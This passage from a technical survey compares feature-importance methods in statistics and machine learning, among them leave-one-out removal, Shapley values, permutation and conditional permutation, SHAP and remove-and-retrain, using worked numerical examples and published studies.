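Some researchers recommend Shapley values for correlated features because two interchangeable features both get positive scores, whereas leave-one-out removal gives both zero. In *Feature Importance*, Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman agree that Shapley values divide the credit but doubt that this solves the problem. Suppose Y = X1 + noise, where X1 has variance 1, and the data contain nine exact copies of X1. Each of the ten columns gets a Shapley value of 0.1. With 99 copies, each column gets 0.01, so X1 looks unimportant even though it alone determines the predictable part of Y.

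These scores can also overstate a feature's importance. If Y is the sum of the nine copies and X1 is not in the equation, the explained variance is 81. Under the symmetry axiom, X1 still gets a tenth of it, or 8.1.

Verdinelli and Wasserman also question whether axioms for dividing earnings among players suit statistics. The Shapley value depends on how a feature performs in every possible set, including many that predict badly and that no analyst would use. The efficiency axiom requires the scores to add up to the total, but there is no obvious reason why importance should be additive when features interact. They find Shapley values hard to interpret as well. A leave-one-out score of 7.2 means that risk rises by 7.2 when the feature is removed, but a Shapley value of 7.2 has no such direct meaning.

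Shapley values add up to the total, a property called efficiency, so each value is a share of that total. The share depends on which other columns are in the table, as the copies of X1 show. This makes it a poor description of a disease or a market, though it may be reasonable for a fixed set of inputs to a working model.

### Axioms designed for statistics

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three axioms of their own:

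- A feature scores zero exactly when the best prediction does not depend on it.
- The score does not depend on how the feature is related to the other features.
- In a linear model, the score is the square of the feature's coefficient.

The decorrelated score, the value LOCO would take if the feature were independent of the others, satisfies all three once divided by the feature's variance. They call decorrelation a "Faustian bargain" because it requires predictions for combinations of values that rarely occur. In the running example with r = 0.8, treating the features as independent would pair an X1 of 2 with an X2 of −2. The data contain almost no such cases, so the model has to extrapolate. In one of their simulations, where Y depends only on W and another feature is almost exactly 3·W², the estimated decorrelated score was much too low.

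They therefore recommend a normalised version of LOCO:

normalised score of j = leave-one-out score of j ÷ variance left in j after the best prediction from all other features.

In the running example, the normalised score is 0.36/0.36 = 1.00, the squared coefficient. It uses only combinations of feature values that occur in the data, but it removes the effect of correlation completely only in linear models. For example, if Y = X1² + noise and X2 has a correlation of 0.8 with X1, the leave-one-out score of X1 is 1.18, the decorrelated score is 2.00, and the normalised score is 3.28. If the other features determine feature j exactly, the normalised score becomes zero divided by zero.

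As a proof of concept, Verdinelli and Wasserman also sketch a modified Shapley value that gives more weight to sets of features that predict well and correlate only weakly with the feature being scored.

### Should a redundant feature score zero?

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, propose a single requirement, which they call the minimal axiom. A feature should score zero exactly when it is independent of the target given all the other features. They aim to connect importance with variable selection, where researchers already have tests that limit false discoveries.

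Leave-one-out scores satisfy the axiom under standard assumptions, such as a numerical target whose noise is independent of the features, but Shapley values and single-variable scores do not. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give an example with two normally distributed features whose correlation is 0.6 and a target that depends on only one of them. SAGE gives the other feature a clearly positive score, which in the population would be 18% of the explained variance. A biologist who treated every gene with a positive score as a discovery would pursue many genes that are only correlated with a relevant one.

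Du and colleagues accept low scores for redundant features when the scores are used for feature selection, but not when they are used for interpretation. If several measurements reflect the same biological process, scoring them all at zero would hide a source of predictive power.

Despite their different axioms, both sides accept that how to treat correlated features depends on the analyst's goal. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give the example of house prices, where the number of rooms and the floor area carry overlapping information. An analyst interested in their separate contributions may want to give both less importance, while one who only wants good predictions may not.

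The minimal axiom determines which features score zero but not how high the others should score. With a correlation of 0.99 in the running example, a leave-one-out score of 0.02 and a normalised score of 1.00 both satisfy it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, and they suggest filtering out repeated features first. This excludes the case of the copied temperature column, where the scores differ most.

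### Disentangled Feature Importance

Du and colleagues' method, Disentangled Feature Importance (DFI), has three steps:

1. Transform the features into the same number of new variables that are independent of one another.
2. Score each new variable by how much the best prediction varies when that variable changes and the others stay fixed. Since the new variables are independent, none can substitute for another.
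3. Pass the scores back to the original features. Each feature receives every new variable's score multiplied by the square of the feature's sensitivity to that variable, averaged over the data.

For normally distributed features in a linear model, DFI reproduces Genizi's 1993 method of dividing R². With two features of variance 1, its scores equal the Shapley values. Each feature in the running example gets 1.80, and the proxy gets 0.405 in the example Y = X1 + noise with r = 0.9.

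The methods differ in other cases. If X1 and X2 are identical and Y is their sum plus noise, the explained variance is 4 and the Shapley values are 2 each. Du and colleagues represent the shared value by one new variable and give each feature the full 4, arguing that both carry the whole signal. But in the running example, the DFI scores approach 2 as the correlation approaches 1. The result therefore depends on how the analyst constructs the new variables, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. They describe DFI as a family of measures, each with its own settings.

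DFI scores are not always shares of a total either. In the earlier case, X1 is the square of X2 and Y depends only on X1, so both leave-one-out scores are zero. If X2 is standard normal and the analyst rescales X1 and the predictable part of Y to a variance of 1, DFI gives X1 a score of 2 and X2 a score of 1. Both scores are positive, as intended, but X1's score is twice the explainable variance.

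Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that DFI can inflate the scores of irrelevant features, and they report many false discoveries in their experiments. Du and colleagues themselves warn that a high score does not show that a feature is indispensable or belongs in a minimal set. DFI is best suited to finding which measurements reflect a signal, but an analyst who uses it to select features will keep duplicates.

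### Taking the largest gain

Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, consider a scientist looking for genes related to a disease. Measuring more genes from the same biological mechanism should not make the mechanism look less important, but with Shapley values it can. Their example has three independent fair bits, f1, f2 and f3, and a target that is 1 when f1 is 1 and at least one of f2 and f3 is 1. The Shapley values are 0.65 bits for f1 and 0.15 bits each for f2 and f3. After they add three copies of f1, its score falls to 0.15, while f2 and f3 rise to 0.18 and rank above it.

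They propose three axioms. A feature must score at least its leave-one-out score. Deleting other features must never raise its score. Among all scores that meet these two conditions, the analyst must use the smallest. Catav and colleagues prove that only one measure satisfies all three:

marginal contribution importance of j = the largest value of v(S with j) − v(S) over all sets S.

In the example, f1 scores 0.75 bits and the others score 0.25 bits, however many copies there are. The score is never lower than the single-variable score, the leave-one-out score or the Shapley value. In the running example, it is 3.24 when r = 0.8 and 0.36 when r = −0.8.

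Catav and colleagues tested marginal contribution importance on 571 breast cancer patients and 50 genes, some with known links to the disease. They rated how well each method placed the linked genes in its top three, with 1 as a perfect rating. Marginal contribution importance scored 1.00, Shapley values 0.77 and leave-one-out scores 0.30. When they added three copies of the top gene, the Shapley ranking changed considerably at the top, while the top five under marginal contribution importance stayed the same. But single-variable scoring also had a rating of 1.00, and its scores did not change when the gene was copied. The authors infer that these genes have little joint information, so the data could not show the main advantage of searching over sets.

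The maximum gain is also likely to be inflated by chance when an analyst estimates thousands of gains from limited data.

*Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* raises a causal objection, based on a "blood relation" axiom under which a feature matters only if it causes the target, the target causes it, or the two have a common cause. The earlier recording of pure noise has no such link to the target, but it helps a model clean up another measurement. Marginal contribution importance must therefore give it a positive score, while the axiom requires zero. The positive score is right for someone building a predictor, but a scientist looking for causes would prefer zero.

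### Taking the smallest gain

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, replace the Shapley average with the minimum. A feature's score is then its smallest gain over all sets, which under squared error is the quantity that Hi-Fi calls unique. (Hi-Fi's largest gain is the marginal contribution importance.) They illustrate the change with a chain in which X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences Y, with independent noise of variance 1 added at each step:

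| Feature | Alone | On removal | Shapley value | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| X2 | 2 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| X3 | 3 | 1 | 1.83 | 1 |

Once X3 is available, X1 and X2 add nothing, and the minimum is zero for both.

The method assumes what Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity, which means that a feature that adds nothing to one set adds nothing to any larger set. The smallest gain is then zero exactly when the leave-one-out score is zero. The condition fails whenever a feature is useful only in combination with others. Both exclusive-or features, the recording of noise, and the review session from the earlier examples would score zero, even though they are useful in the full model.

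The example Y = Z·W + noise, again with r = 0.6, shows how far the methods can diverge under squared error. (The DFI column uses the standard transformation for normal features.)

| Feature | On removal | Shapley value | Decorrelated | DFI | Largest gain | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.64 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.82 | 1 | 0 |
| W | 1 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0 |

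MinShap would discard both features in the equation for Y, a worse error than giving a little credit to a proxy.

When null monotonicity holds, the minimum identifies the same features as removal, so its advantage has to come from better estimates. Zheng and Raskutti ran 100 simulations in each of four settings, with 3,000 cases, 20 features and 50 random orders. They measured how much the selected features overlapped from one simulation to the next, where 1 means identical selections. MinShap scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and LOCO between 0.67 and 0.74. When they ran LOCO repeatedly on random halves of the data and kept only the features it selected most often, its scores rose to between 0.72 and 1.00. Its accuracy was then similar to MinShap's in three of the four settings. Much of MinShap's advantage seems to come from pooling many comparisons, which an analyst can also do with leave-one-out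 scores, though repeating LOCO took considerably longer in these tests.

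## Scores that disturb a trained model without retraining it

An analyst can avoid refitting by keeping the trained model fixed, disturbing the values in one input column, and measuring how much worse the predictions get. The score describes model reliance, or how much this trained model depends on that column. Because the analyst never trains a new model, the score doesn't measure what one could have learned from the remaining features.

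### Permutation importance

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, but it works for any trained model f:

1. Measure the average loss of f on a data set.
2. Shuffle the values of feature j among the cases, leaving the other columns and the target unchanged.
3. Feed the altered data to f and measure the average loss again.
4. Subtract the loss in step 1 from the loss in step 3.
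5. Restore the column and repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next feature.

In symbols, if Xⱼ′ is the shuffled column,

permutation score of j = average of L(Y, f(Xⱼ′, other features)) − average of L(Y, f(all features)).

Analysts usually repeat the shuffle several times and average the results. Scoring the 12 features in the bike-sharing data this way takes one training run, instead of the 13 needed for leave-one-out removal.

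In the running example, the best model predicts X1 + X2 and has a loss of 1.00. After X1 is shuffled, the error is X1 − X1′ plus the noise. X1 and X1′ are independent and each has variance 1, so the loss rises to 3.00. The score is 2.00, compared with a leave-one-out score of 0.36. Part of the gap arises because the model isn't refitted, so the coefficient of X2 stays at 1 instead of rising to 1.8. That alone would raise the score to 1.00, which is the increase in loss from setting X1 to its mean. The other 1.00 arises because shuffling replaces the true values of X1 with false ones.

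Hooker and Mentch (2019) show in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected permutation score is twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, whatever the correlations between features. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that for perfect predictors under squared error, the permutation score is twice the decorrelated score of Verdinelli and Wasserman.

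For the earlier model that predicts 1.8·X1 and ignores X2, the permutation scores are 6.48 for X1 and zero for X2.

### A high score for a feature with no information

A feature can have a high permutation score even if it carries no information about the target. In a counterexample from Ewald and colleagues, X1 and Y are independent standard normal variables, X2 is an exact copy of X1, and the model predicts X1 − X2. On unshuffled data this prediction is always zero, the best possible guess, so the loss equals the variance of Y, which is 1. Replacing X1 with a shuffled version, X1′, changes the error to Y − X1′ + X2. These three terms are independent and each has variance 1, so the loss rises to 3.

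X1 therefore has a permutation score of 2, but its leave-one-out score, single-variable score and Shapley value are all zero. The permutation score correctly reflects that the model's accuracy depends on X1 matching X2. It is misleading only if read as evidence about Y.

The problem can remain even when features are independent. In the exclusive-or case, shuffling either feature reduces a perfect model to chance, although neither feature is associated with the target on its own. Ewald and colleagues show that a feature with a nonzero permutation score is associated with the target on its own if it is independent of the other features given the target. That condition is hard to verify and often false.

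### Shuffling one column, or all but one

Atmospheric scientists use permutation importance in two directions. Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1*, describe both and apply them to forecasts of severe weather and icy roads. Backward permutation is the procedure above, which starts with every column intact and shuffles one. Forward permutation starts with every column shuffled and restores one:

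backward score of j = loss with only j shuffled − loss with nothing shuffled,

forward score of j = loss with everything shuffled − loss with everything except j shuffled.

The backward score parallels leave-one-out removal, since both compare the full set of features with the full set minus j. The forward score parallels single-variable scoring, since both compare j alone with nothing. The numbers can still differ widely. The table uses the model X1 + X2 from the running example, with each column shuffled separately:

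| Correlation r | Backward | Leave-one-out | Forward | Single-variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 2.00 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.00 | 0.36 | 3.60 | 3.24 |

The forward score is 2 + 2r, so it rises with the correlation, as the single-variable score does. The backward score stays at 2.00, while the leave-one-out score falls as the correlation between the features gets stronger, whether positive or negative.

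Forward permutation also gives a score of zero to a proxy that the model doesn't use. In the earlier example, where Y = X1 + noise and r = 0.9, the best model's prediction is X1. Restoring X2 doesn't change that prediction, so X2 scores zero, although a model trained on X2 alone would explain 0.81 units of variance. An analyst looking for a cheap substitute for X1 would therefore have to train that model.

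Single-pass permutation tests each feature once. In multi-pass backward permutation, the analyst keeps the highest-scoring feature shuffled, shuffles each remaining feature in turn to find the second, and so on. The forward version starts with every feature shuffled and restores them one at a time, keeping the highest-scoring feature restored at each step. Flora and colleagues explain that a 2015 study of weather radar introduced the multi-pass method to imitate backward selection without refitting. Unlike backward selection, which usually drops the weakest feature first, backward permutation shuffles the strongest first. Ranking ten features takes 55 rounds of shuffling but only one trained model.

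In the running example with r = 0.8, the first shuffle raises the loss by 2.00 and the second by a further 3.60. The second increase is larger because X2, while intact, still predicted part of what X1 contributes. Flora and colleagues warn that later rounds are less reliable because they depend on combinations of features that the data sample poorly. The documentation of their software, scikit-explain's *Permutation Importance*, shows how to run both directions and mark correlated pairs on the chart. Flora and colleagues also note that another research group swaps the meanings of "forward" and "backward".

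Shuffling the columns of a feature group together, so that each case receives another case's values for the whole group, parallels leave-one-group-out removal. Shuffling all the columns outside the group parallels leave-one-group-in.

Researchers disagree about which data to shuffle. Flora and colleagues use the training data because they want to know how the model relies on a feature, regardless of how well it generalises. If a model learned to predict icy roads from temperatures below −10 °C, a test set with temperatures between −5 and 5 °C would hide that reliance. Ewald and colleagues recommend separate test data, since a model that has fitted random noise will appear to need the noise columns when it is scored on its training data. Training data can show what a model learned, including its mistakes, but conclusions about the world require test data.

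### Inputs that cannot occur

Shuffling a feature combines its value from one case with the remaining features of a different case. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a medical model uses sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy makes the analyst evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Borgonovo and colleagues give the example of retired children. The training data contain no such cases, so the model has to extrapolate.

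Hooker and Mentch measured the effect on a linear target with ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1. X1 through X5 have a coefficient of 1, and X9 has a coefficient of 1.2. Only X1 and X2 are correlated. When that correlation was zero, linear models, random forests and neural networks all ranked the features by their coefficients. When it was 0.9, with 2,000 cases, the forests and networks ranked X1 and X2 above X3, X4 and X5, and often above X9. The linear models kept the correct order because they extrapolate linearly, which matches the target.

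For a smaller example, suppose a forest is trained on data where Y = X1 + noise and X2 is irrelevant but strongly correlated with X1. Almost all the data lie near the diagonal X1 = X2, so two corners of the X1-X2 square are nearly empty. In an empty corner, each tree extends a prediction from one end of the diagonal or the other, depending on where its splits fall. Predictions there change with X2, and shuffling X2 moves many cases into those corners. X2 therefore gets a positive score although it has no effect on Y.

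Other studies found that correlation lowers permutation scores. Flora and colleagues suspect that this happens in their hail forecasts, where radar reflectivity and updraft strength may rank too low because they share information about a storm's intensity. For example, if a linear model splits a coefficient of 1 equally between two identical columns with variance 1, each column scores 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, a quarter of what a single column would score. In flexible models, extrapolation raises scores instead, so an analyst can't tell from correlation alone whether a score is too high or too low.

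One practical response is to remove near-duplicate features first. In *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 2*, Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022) cut their severe-weather data from 113 features to about 30 and their road data from 30 to 11, with little change in forecast quality. They also checked how well each method's ranking matched the features' contributions to performance. Permutation methods generally did worse than alternatives such as SHAP before the cut, but ordinary permutation importance did best after it. The scores then describe the smaller model, which is a drawback only if the analyst has to explain the original.

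### Conditional permutation

The other response is to replace feature j only with values that are plausible given the other features. One way to do this is to shuffle residuals:

1. Train a second model to predict feature j from all the other features.
2. Subtract its predictions from the actual values of j. The differences are the residuals.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the cases and add them back to the predictions.
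4. Use the results as the new column j, feed the data to the original model f, and measure the rise in loss.

The new column is

X̃ⱼ = (prediction of j from the other features) + (shuffled residual).

In the running example, X1 = 0.8·X2 + e, where the residual e has variance 0.36. Replacing e with the e from another case raises the loss from 1.00 to 1.72, so X1 scores 0.72, twice its leave-one-out score. In the counterexample with the model X1 − X2, every residual is zero, so the replacement changes nothing and X1 scores zero.

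Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, prove that the factor of two holds generally under squared error, provided that both models converge to the best predictors and the residuals are independent of the other features. This corrects an earlier theorem by Hooker and colleagues, who had concluded that conditional permutation and removal give the same value. If the analyst makes n replacements for each case and averages the model's predictions before measuring the loss, the score converges to

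(1 + 1/n) × leave-one-out score.

Dividing by 1 + 1/n removes the excess.

This approach still needs one additional model per feature, as leave-one-out removal does. When Hooker and Mentch revised their paper with Zhou, they made this point in a subtitle ending "There Is No Free Variable Importance". But the additional models predict features instead of the target. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that relationships among features are often simpler than how features relate to the target, and an analyst can learn the relationships among features from cases whose outcomes are unknown.

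Conditional permutation also has an advantage over leave-one-out removal for features that add nothing given the others. Leave-one-out removal subtracts the errors of two separately trained models, which rarely cancel exactly, while conditional permutation compares one model with itself. The score for such a feature averages zero if either f or the model that generates the replacements is right. If f ignores the feature, even implausible replacements have no effect. If the replacements follow the correct distribution, the average loss stays the same even when f uses the feature. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, in a linear setting with normal features, the average error of conditional permutation for such a feature shrinks in proportion to 1/n² as the number of training cases n grows, compared with 1/n for leave-one-out removal.

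For the same reason, Ewald and colleagues can state that a nonzero conditional permutation score implies conditional dependence for any model f. In the earlier example, Y and X1 each equal X2² plus independent noise. A linear model relies on X1, and removing X1 raises its risk by 1.6. Conditional permutation correctly gives X1 a score of zero only if the second model captures the curved relationship between X1 and X2.

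Shuffling residuals can still produce impossible values. Borgonovo and colleagues simulate two features that lie between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.95, and some of the new points fall outside that range. They suggest converting each feature to a normal scale by rank, shuffling the residuals there and converting back, which keeps the new values within the observed range. If the features follow a Gaussian copula, meaning that they are jointly normal after this conversion, the new points also have the same distribution as the original data.

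An analyst can also preserve a feature's relationship with only some of the other features, which Ewald and colleagues describe as relative feature importance. Preserving no relationships gives ordinary permutation importance, and preserving all of them gives the conditional version. A doctor could use relative feature importance to ask whether a particular set of cheap tests can replace an expensive one.

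### Averaging over missing values

Marginalisation removes features by averaging the model's predictions over the values they might have had, as SAGE does. If S is the set of features that the analyst keeps, there are two versions:

marginal: f_S = average of f(features in S, missing features drawn from the whole data set),

conditional: f_S = average of f(features in S, missing features drawn from cases that match S).

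The analyst then measures the loss of f_S instead of f. In the running example with only X1 available, the marginal version predicts X1, while the conditional version predicts 1.8·X1.

The table compares the methods for the model X1 + X2 with r = 0.8. The middle column is the rise in loss when the analyst removes X1. The last column is the fall in loss when the analyst starts with both features removed and restores X1:

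| How the analyst removes features | X1 removed | Only X1 restored |
|---|---|---|
| retraining | 0.36 | 3.24 |
| shuffling | 2.00 | 3.60 |
| conditional shuffling | 0.72 | 6.48 |
| marginal averaging | 1.00 | 2.60 |
| conditional averaging | 0.36 | 3.24 |

Conditional averaging matches retraining here because, as with SAGE, the model is the best possible predictor.

Marginal averaging can produce negative scores. Suppose the model is X1 − X2 and the two features are identical. Keeping only X1 and averaging over X2 changes the prediction from 0 to X1. The loss rises from 1 to 2, so X1 gets a score of −1.

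### Bike rentals

Ewald and colleagues compare permutation with leave-one-out removal on the bike-sharing data, which cover 731 days and 12 features. Their random forest explains 90% of the variance on test data. The two methods rank the features differently, which leaves the analyst unsure what determines the number of rentals.

The paper describes its rankings inconsistently. The introduction says that both lists of the top six features include temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011. A later passage gives the leave-one-out list as weather situation, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday, which omits humidity and the number of days. The rankings conflict in both versions.

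Ewald and colleagues conclude that the features on the leave-one-out list are associated with rentals given all the others. They add that the top features by permutation may score high because of information they share with other features, or may not be associated with rentals at all. The first conclusion assumes that the forest is close to the best possible predictor and that the scores are not chance differences between fitted models. As the earlier example with noise columns showed, even a useless feature can have a positive estimate.

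### Five variables with a known equation

The simulation by Ewald and colleagues, partly described earlier, removes the doubt about what determines the target. X1, X3 and X5 are independent standard normal variables. X2 is almost identical to X1, X4 is X3 plus a little noise, and

Y = X4 + X5 + X4·X5 + noise.

They drew 10,000 cases and used 70% to train a linear model with all pairwise products and a random forest. Both explained more than 99% of the variance on the remaining cases. The methods identified these features:

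| Method | Linear model | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| single-variable scoring | X3, X4, X5 | X3, X4, X5 |
| conditional averaging, one feature kept | X3, X4, X5 | X3, X4, X5 |
| permutation | X1, X2, X4, X5 | X4, X5 |
| leave-one-out removal | X5 | X5 |
| conditional permutation | X5 | X5 |

Permutation missed X3, probably because both models relied on X4 instead. In the linear model, it also scored X1 and X2 as important, although they are unrelated to Y. The fitted model contained the term 0.36·X1 − 0.36·X2, which is almost exactly zero on real data but not after shuffling. The linear formula therefore gives each of these two features a score of about 2 × 0.36² = 0.26, compared with about 4.02 for X5. This shows that ordinary training can produce the X1 − X2 counterexample. With marginal averaging, the same term gave X1 and X2 negative scores.

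As explained earlier, X4 is also associated with Y given all the other features, although Ewald and colleagues list only X5. A small change in X4 changes Y by 1 + X5 times that amount, and (1 + X5)² averages 2. Multiplying this by 0.01, the variance of the noise in X4, gives a leave-one-out score of 0.02. The stated noise level of 0.1 must be a standard deviation, since Y's noise has the same stated size and the linear model's test error was only 0.0103. X4's score is therefore about 1% of X5's, which is easy to mistake for zero on a chart.

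### SHAP summaries, tree splits and gradients

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, scores features for one case at a time while keeping the model fixed. It takes the difference between that case's prediction and the average prediction, and uses the Shapley formula to give each feature a share of it. A SHAP summary averages the absolute size of each feature's share over many cases. Like several other popular scores, SHAP doesn't measure a change in loss.

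As Ewald and colleagues point out, this calculation does not use the true target. Suppose a model uses the value of X1, a standard normal variable, as its prediction of a target unrelated to X1. The SHAP summary gives X1 a score of 0.80, the variable's average absolute value. Its permutation score is zero because shuffling X1 does not make the predictions any less accurate. Flora and colleagues therefore distinguish relevance, which concerns the size of predictions, from importance, which concerns performance. SHAP can also create impossible inputs because, as Borgonovo and colleagues note, its usual calculation combines values from unrelated cases.

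Tree split scores come from the training process, so computing them doesn't require disturbing the trained model. Each split in a decision tree makes the target more uniform within the resulting groups, and a feature's score is the total improvement from its splits. Flora and colleagues warn that this score favours features with many distinct values. If two features are identical, they offer equally good splits, so their scores depend on how the algorithm breaks ties.

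A gradient measures how fast the prediction changes when one feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. It describes the model only near one case. The prediction X1² has a gradient of zero at X1 = 0, although it depends on X1 everywhere else. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplying by the difference in the feature between the two inputs.

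### Kinds of zero

Because these methods measure different things, a score of zero can have several meanings. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate five:

- Functional: changing the feature never changes the model's prediction.
- Marginal: the feature and the target are independent.
- Conditional: the feature and the target are independent given all the other features.
- Risk-based: the best model in a chosen class predicts just as well without the feature.
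- Causal: setting the feature by intervention doesn't change the distribution of the target.

A feature can be zero in one sense and not in another:

| Feature | Zero | Not zero |
|---|---|---|
| either half of an exclusive-or | marginal | conditional, risk-based, functional, causal |
| one of two identical features that the model averages | conditional, risk-based | marginal, functional |
| an early step in a causal chain, when the last step is also in the data | conditional, risk-based, functional | marginal, causal |
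| a feature that affects only the target's spread, under squared error | risk-based, functional | marginal, conditional, causal |

Some kinds of zero importance coincide under further assumptions. The marginal and causal zeros are the same if an experimenter assigns the feature at random. The conditional and risk-based zeros are the same if the loss is lowest for the true probabilities and the model class contains them.

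Raskutti and colleagues tested several methods on ten simulated data sets. They applied permutation importance and integrated gradients to the true equation instead of a trained model, but they fitted models for leave-one-out removal and tree split scores. Permutation importance picked out the same features as integrated gradients on all ten data sets, so it behaved like a functional measure. When features came in nearly identical pairs, it scored both features highly. Leave-one-out removal scored every feature in those pairs so low that estimation error made them indistinguishable from the irrelevant features.

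Permutation importance depends on whether a feature helps the model predict the target, not only on whether the model uses it. A model that outputs X1 as its prediction of an unrelated target depends entirely on X1, but X1's permutation score is zero because using it doesn't improve the predictions.

Raskutti and colleagues apply the same distinctions to fairness. Demographic parity requires a model's predictions to be independent of a protected attribute such as race. This is a marginal zero, with the prediction in place of the target. A lender that deletes the attribute before training guarantees only a functional zero, so the predictions can still differ between groups if postcode and income act as proxies.

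## Removing and keeping pixels, words and network components

A network that classifies images may receive 50,000 pixels, and a language model may receive thousands of words. Each layer's outputs are also inputs to the next layer, so an analyst can treat an internal unit as an input variable too. Training once with all the pixels and once without each pixel would take 50,001 runs and reveal little, because neighbouring pixels can substitute for each other. Researchers therefore usually remove many parts at once to test whether the network needs them, or keep only those parts to test whether they suffice.

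### Remove-and-retrain and keep-and-retrain

Many methods rank the pixels of an image by importance, including the gradients and integrated gradients described earlier. To compare such rankings, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. (Sara Hooker, the lead author, is not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) The steps are:

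1. Train a classifier, then use the method under test to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the top 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

If a ranking is good, replacing its top-ranked pixels should reduce accuracy more than replacing random ones. Keep-and-retrain (KAR) instead replaces every pixel except the top-ranked ones, so a good ranking should preserve accuracy. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 rankings on three image collections and trained five networks for each condition.

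Removing pixels at random shows why the network should be retrained before its accuracy is measured again. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the network is 76.68% accurate on intact images. With 90% of the pixels removed, the original network's accuracy falls to 0.5%, but a retrained network still reaches 63.53%. Most of the fall without retraining therefore comes from the images looking different from those the network was trained on, rather than from lost information.

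Hooker and colleagues found the same problem with an artificial data set in which only four of the 16 features carry information about the target. The other 12 contain noise, much of it shared with the informative four. When they removed the 12 noise features first without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, probably because the model had been using those features to cancel the shared noise. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they started removing the informative features.

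The results for Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, show how differently the two tests can judge a ranking. Accuracy on intact images is 66.65%, and both columns give the accuracy of retrained networks:

| Ranking | Top 10% of pixels kept | Top 90% of pixels removed |
|---|---|---|
| random | 37.2% | 38.1% |
| gradients | 57.5% | 56.1% |
| integrated gradients | 62.6% | 60.3% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 55.3% | 12.4% |
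| VarGrad | 55.0% | 9.2% |

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad add noise to the image 15 times and compute the gradients each time. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance.

The network gets the highest-ranked tenth of each image's pixels in the first column and the lowest-ranked tenth in the second. Integrated gradients does best in the first column but much worse than random in the second, because the pixels it ranks lowest are almost as informative as those it ranks highest. It finds a sufficient set of pixels, but not all the informative ones. Hooker and colleagues prefer removal because keep-and-retrain barely distinguishes between the methods.

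### Negative scores

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that remove-and-retrain is an unfair test of integrated gradients. Integrated gradients can give a pixel a negative score, which means that the pixel counts against the class being scored. If the analyst removes pixels from the highest score down, the most negative ones stay in the image longest, although they may be very informative.

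Suppose fur is visible in 30 cat photographs and 70 dog photographs. Fur then counts in favour of "dog" and against "cat". Removing the pixels with positive scores deletes the fur from the dog photographs but leaves it in the cat photographs. In the altered data, fur appears only with cats, so a retrained network can use it to identify them perfectly. Cai and colleagues prove that such features become more informative after removal.

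One remedy is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. Hooker and colleagues had in effect tried this by squaring the scores, which made gradients and integrated gradients slightly better than random. The sign of the scores therefore explains why these methods did worse than random, but not why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so much better.

Ranking by absolute size also fails when a network ignores one of two duplicate features. The ignored copy gets a low score, so it isn't removed and the retrained network can use it. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer keeping the top-ranked features to removing them. In their tests on three small image collections, integrated gradients consistently came first when they kept the top-ranked pixels, as its theory would predict. This supports keep-and-retrain as a test of whether a method finds pixels that matter to the model, but the test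 can't show whether the method found all of them.

To reduce computation, Cai and colleagues retrain only the network's final layer, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the usual passes through it. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining and made tests on ImageNet practical. In those tests, integrated gradients did no better than random on SwinT, one of the two networks. One possible reason is cancellation. For the function (x1 − x2)², integrated gradients compares the point (1, 1) with (0, 0) along a straight line on which the function is always zero, so both inputs score zero although the function depends on both.

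*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy from 2026, ranks retraining among the more defensible tests of pixel rankings but notes that the computation it requires has limited it to small experiments. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses remove-and-retrain on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Removing the half of the pixels that its method ranks highest cuts accuracy to about 30%, the largest fall among the methods it compares. Information left in the remaining pixels can make a good ranking look bad by keeping accuracy high, so it can't explain a fall this large.

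When a model has only a few inputs, an analyst can retrain it for each one, as with tabular data. In *Explainability and importance estimate of time series classifier via embedded neural network*, Chan, Šimić and Veas (2025) work with recordings that have several channels, such as the three axes of a motion sensor, and retrain without each channel and on each channel alone. Individual time steps are harder to test. Deleting some of them from every channel removes their information but also breaks up the sequence, and either could lower accuracy.

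### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text

For text, researchers often test an explanation of a single prediction without retraining. The explanation is a set of words that supposedly led the model to its prediction. If p is the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted, then

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the chosen words),

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(chosen words alone).

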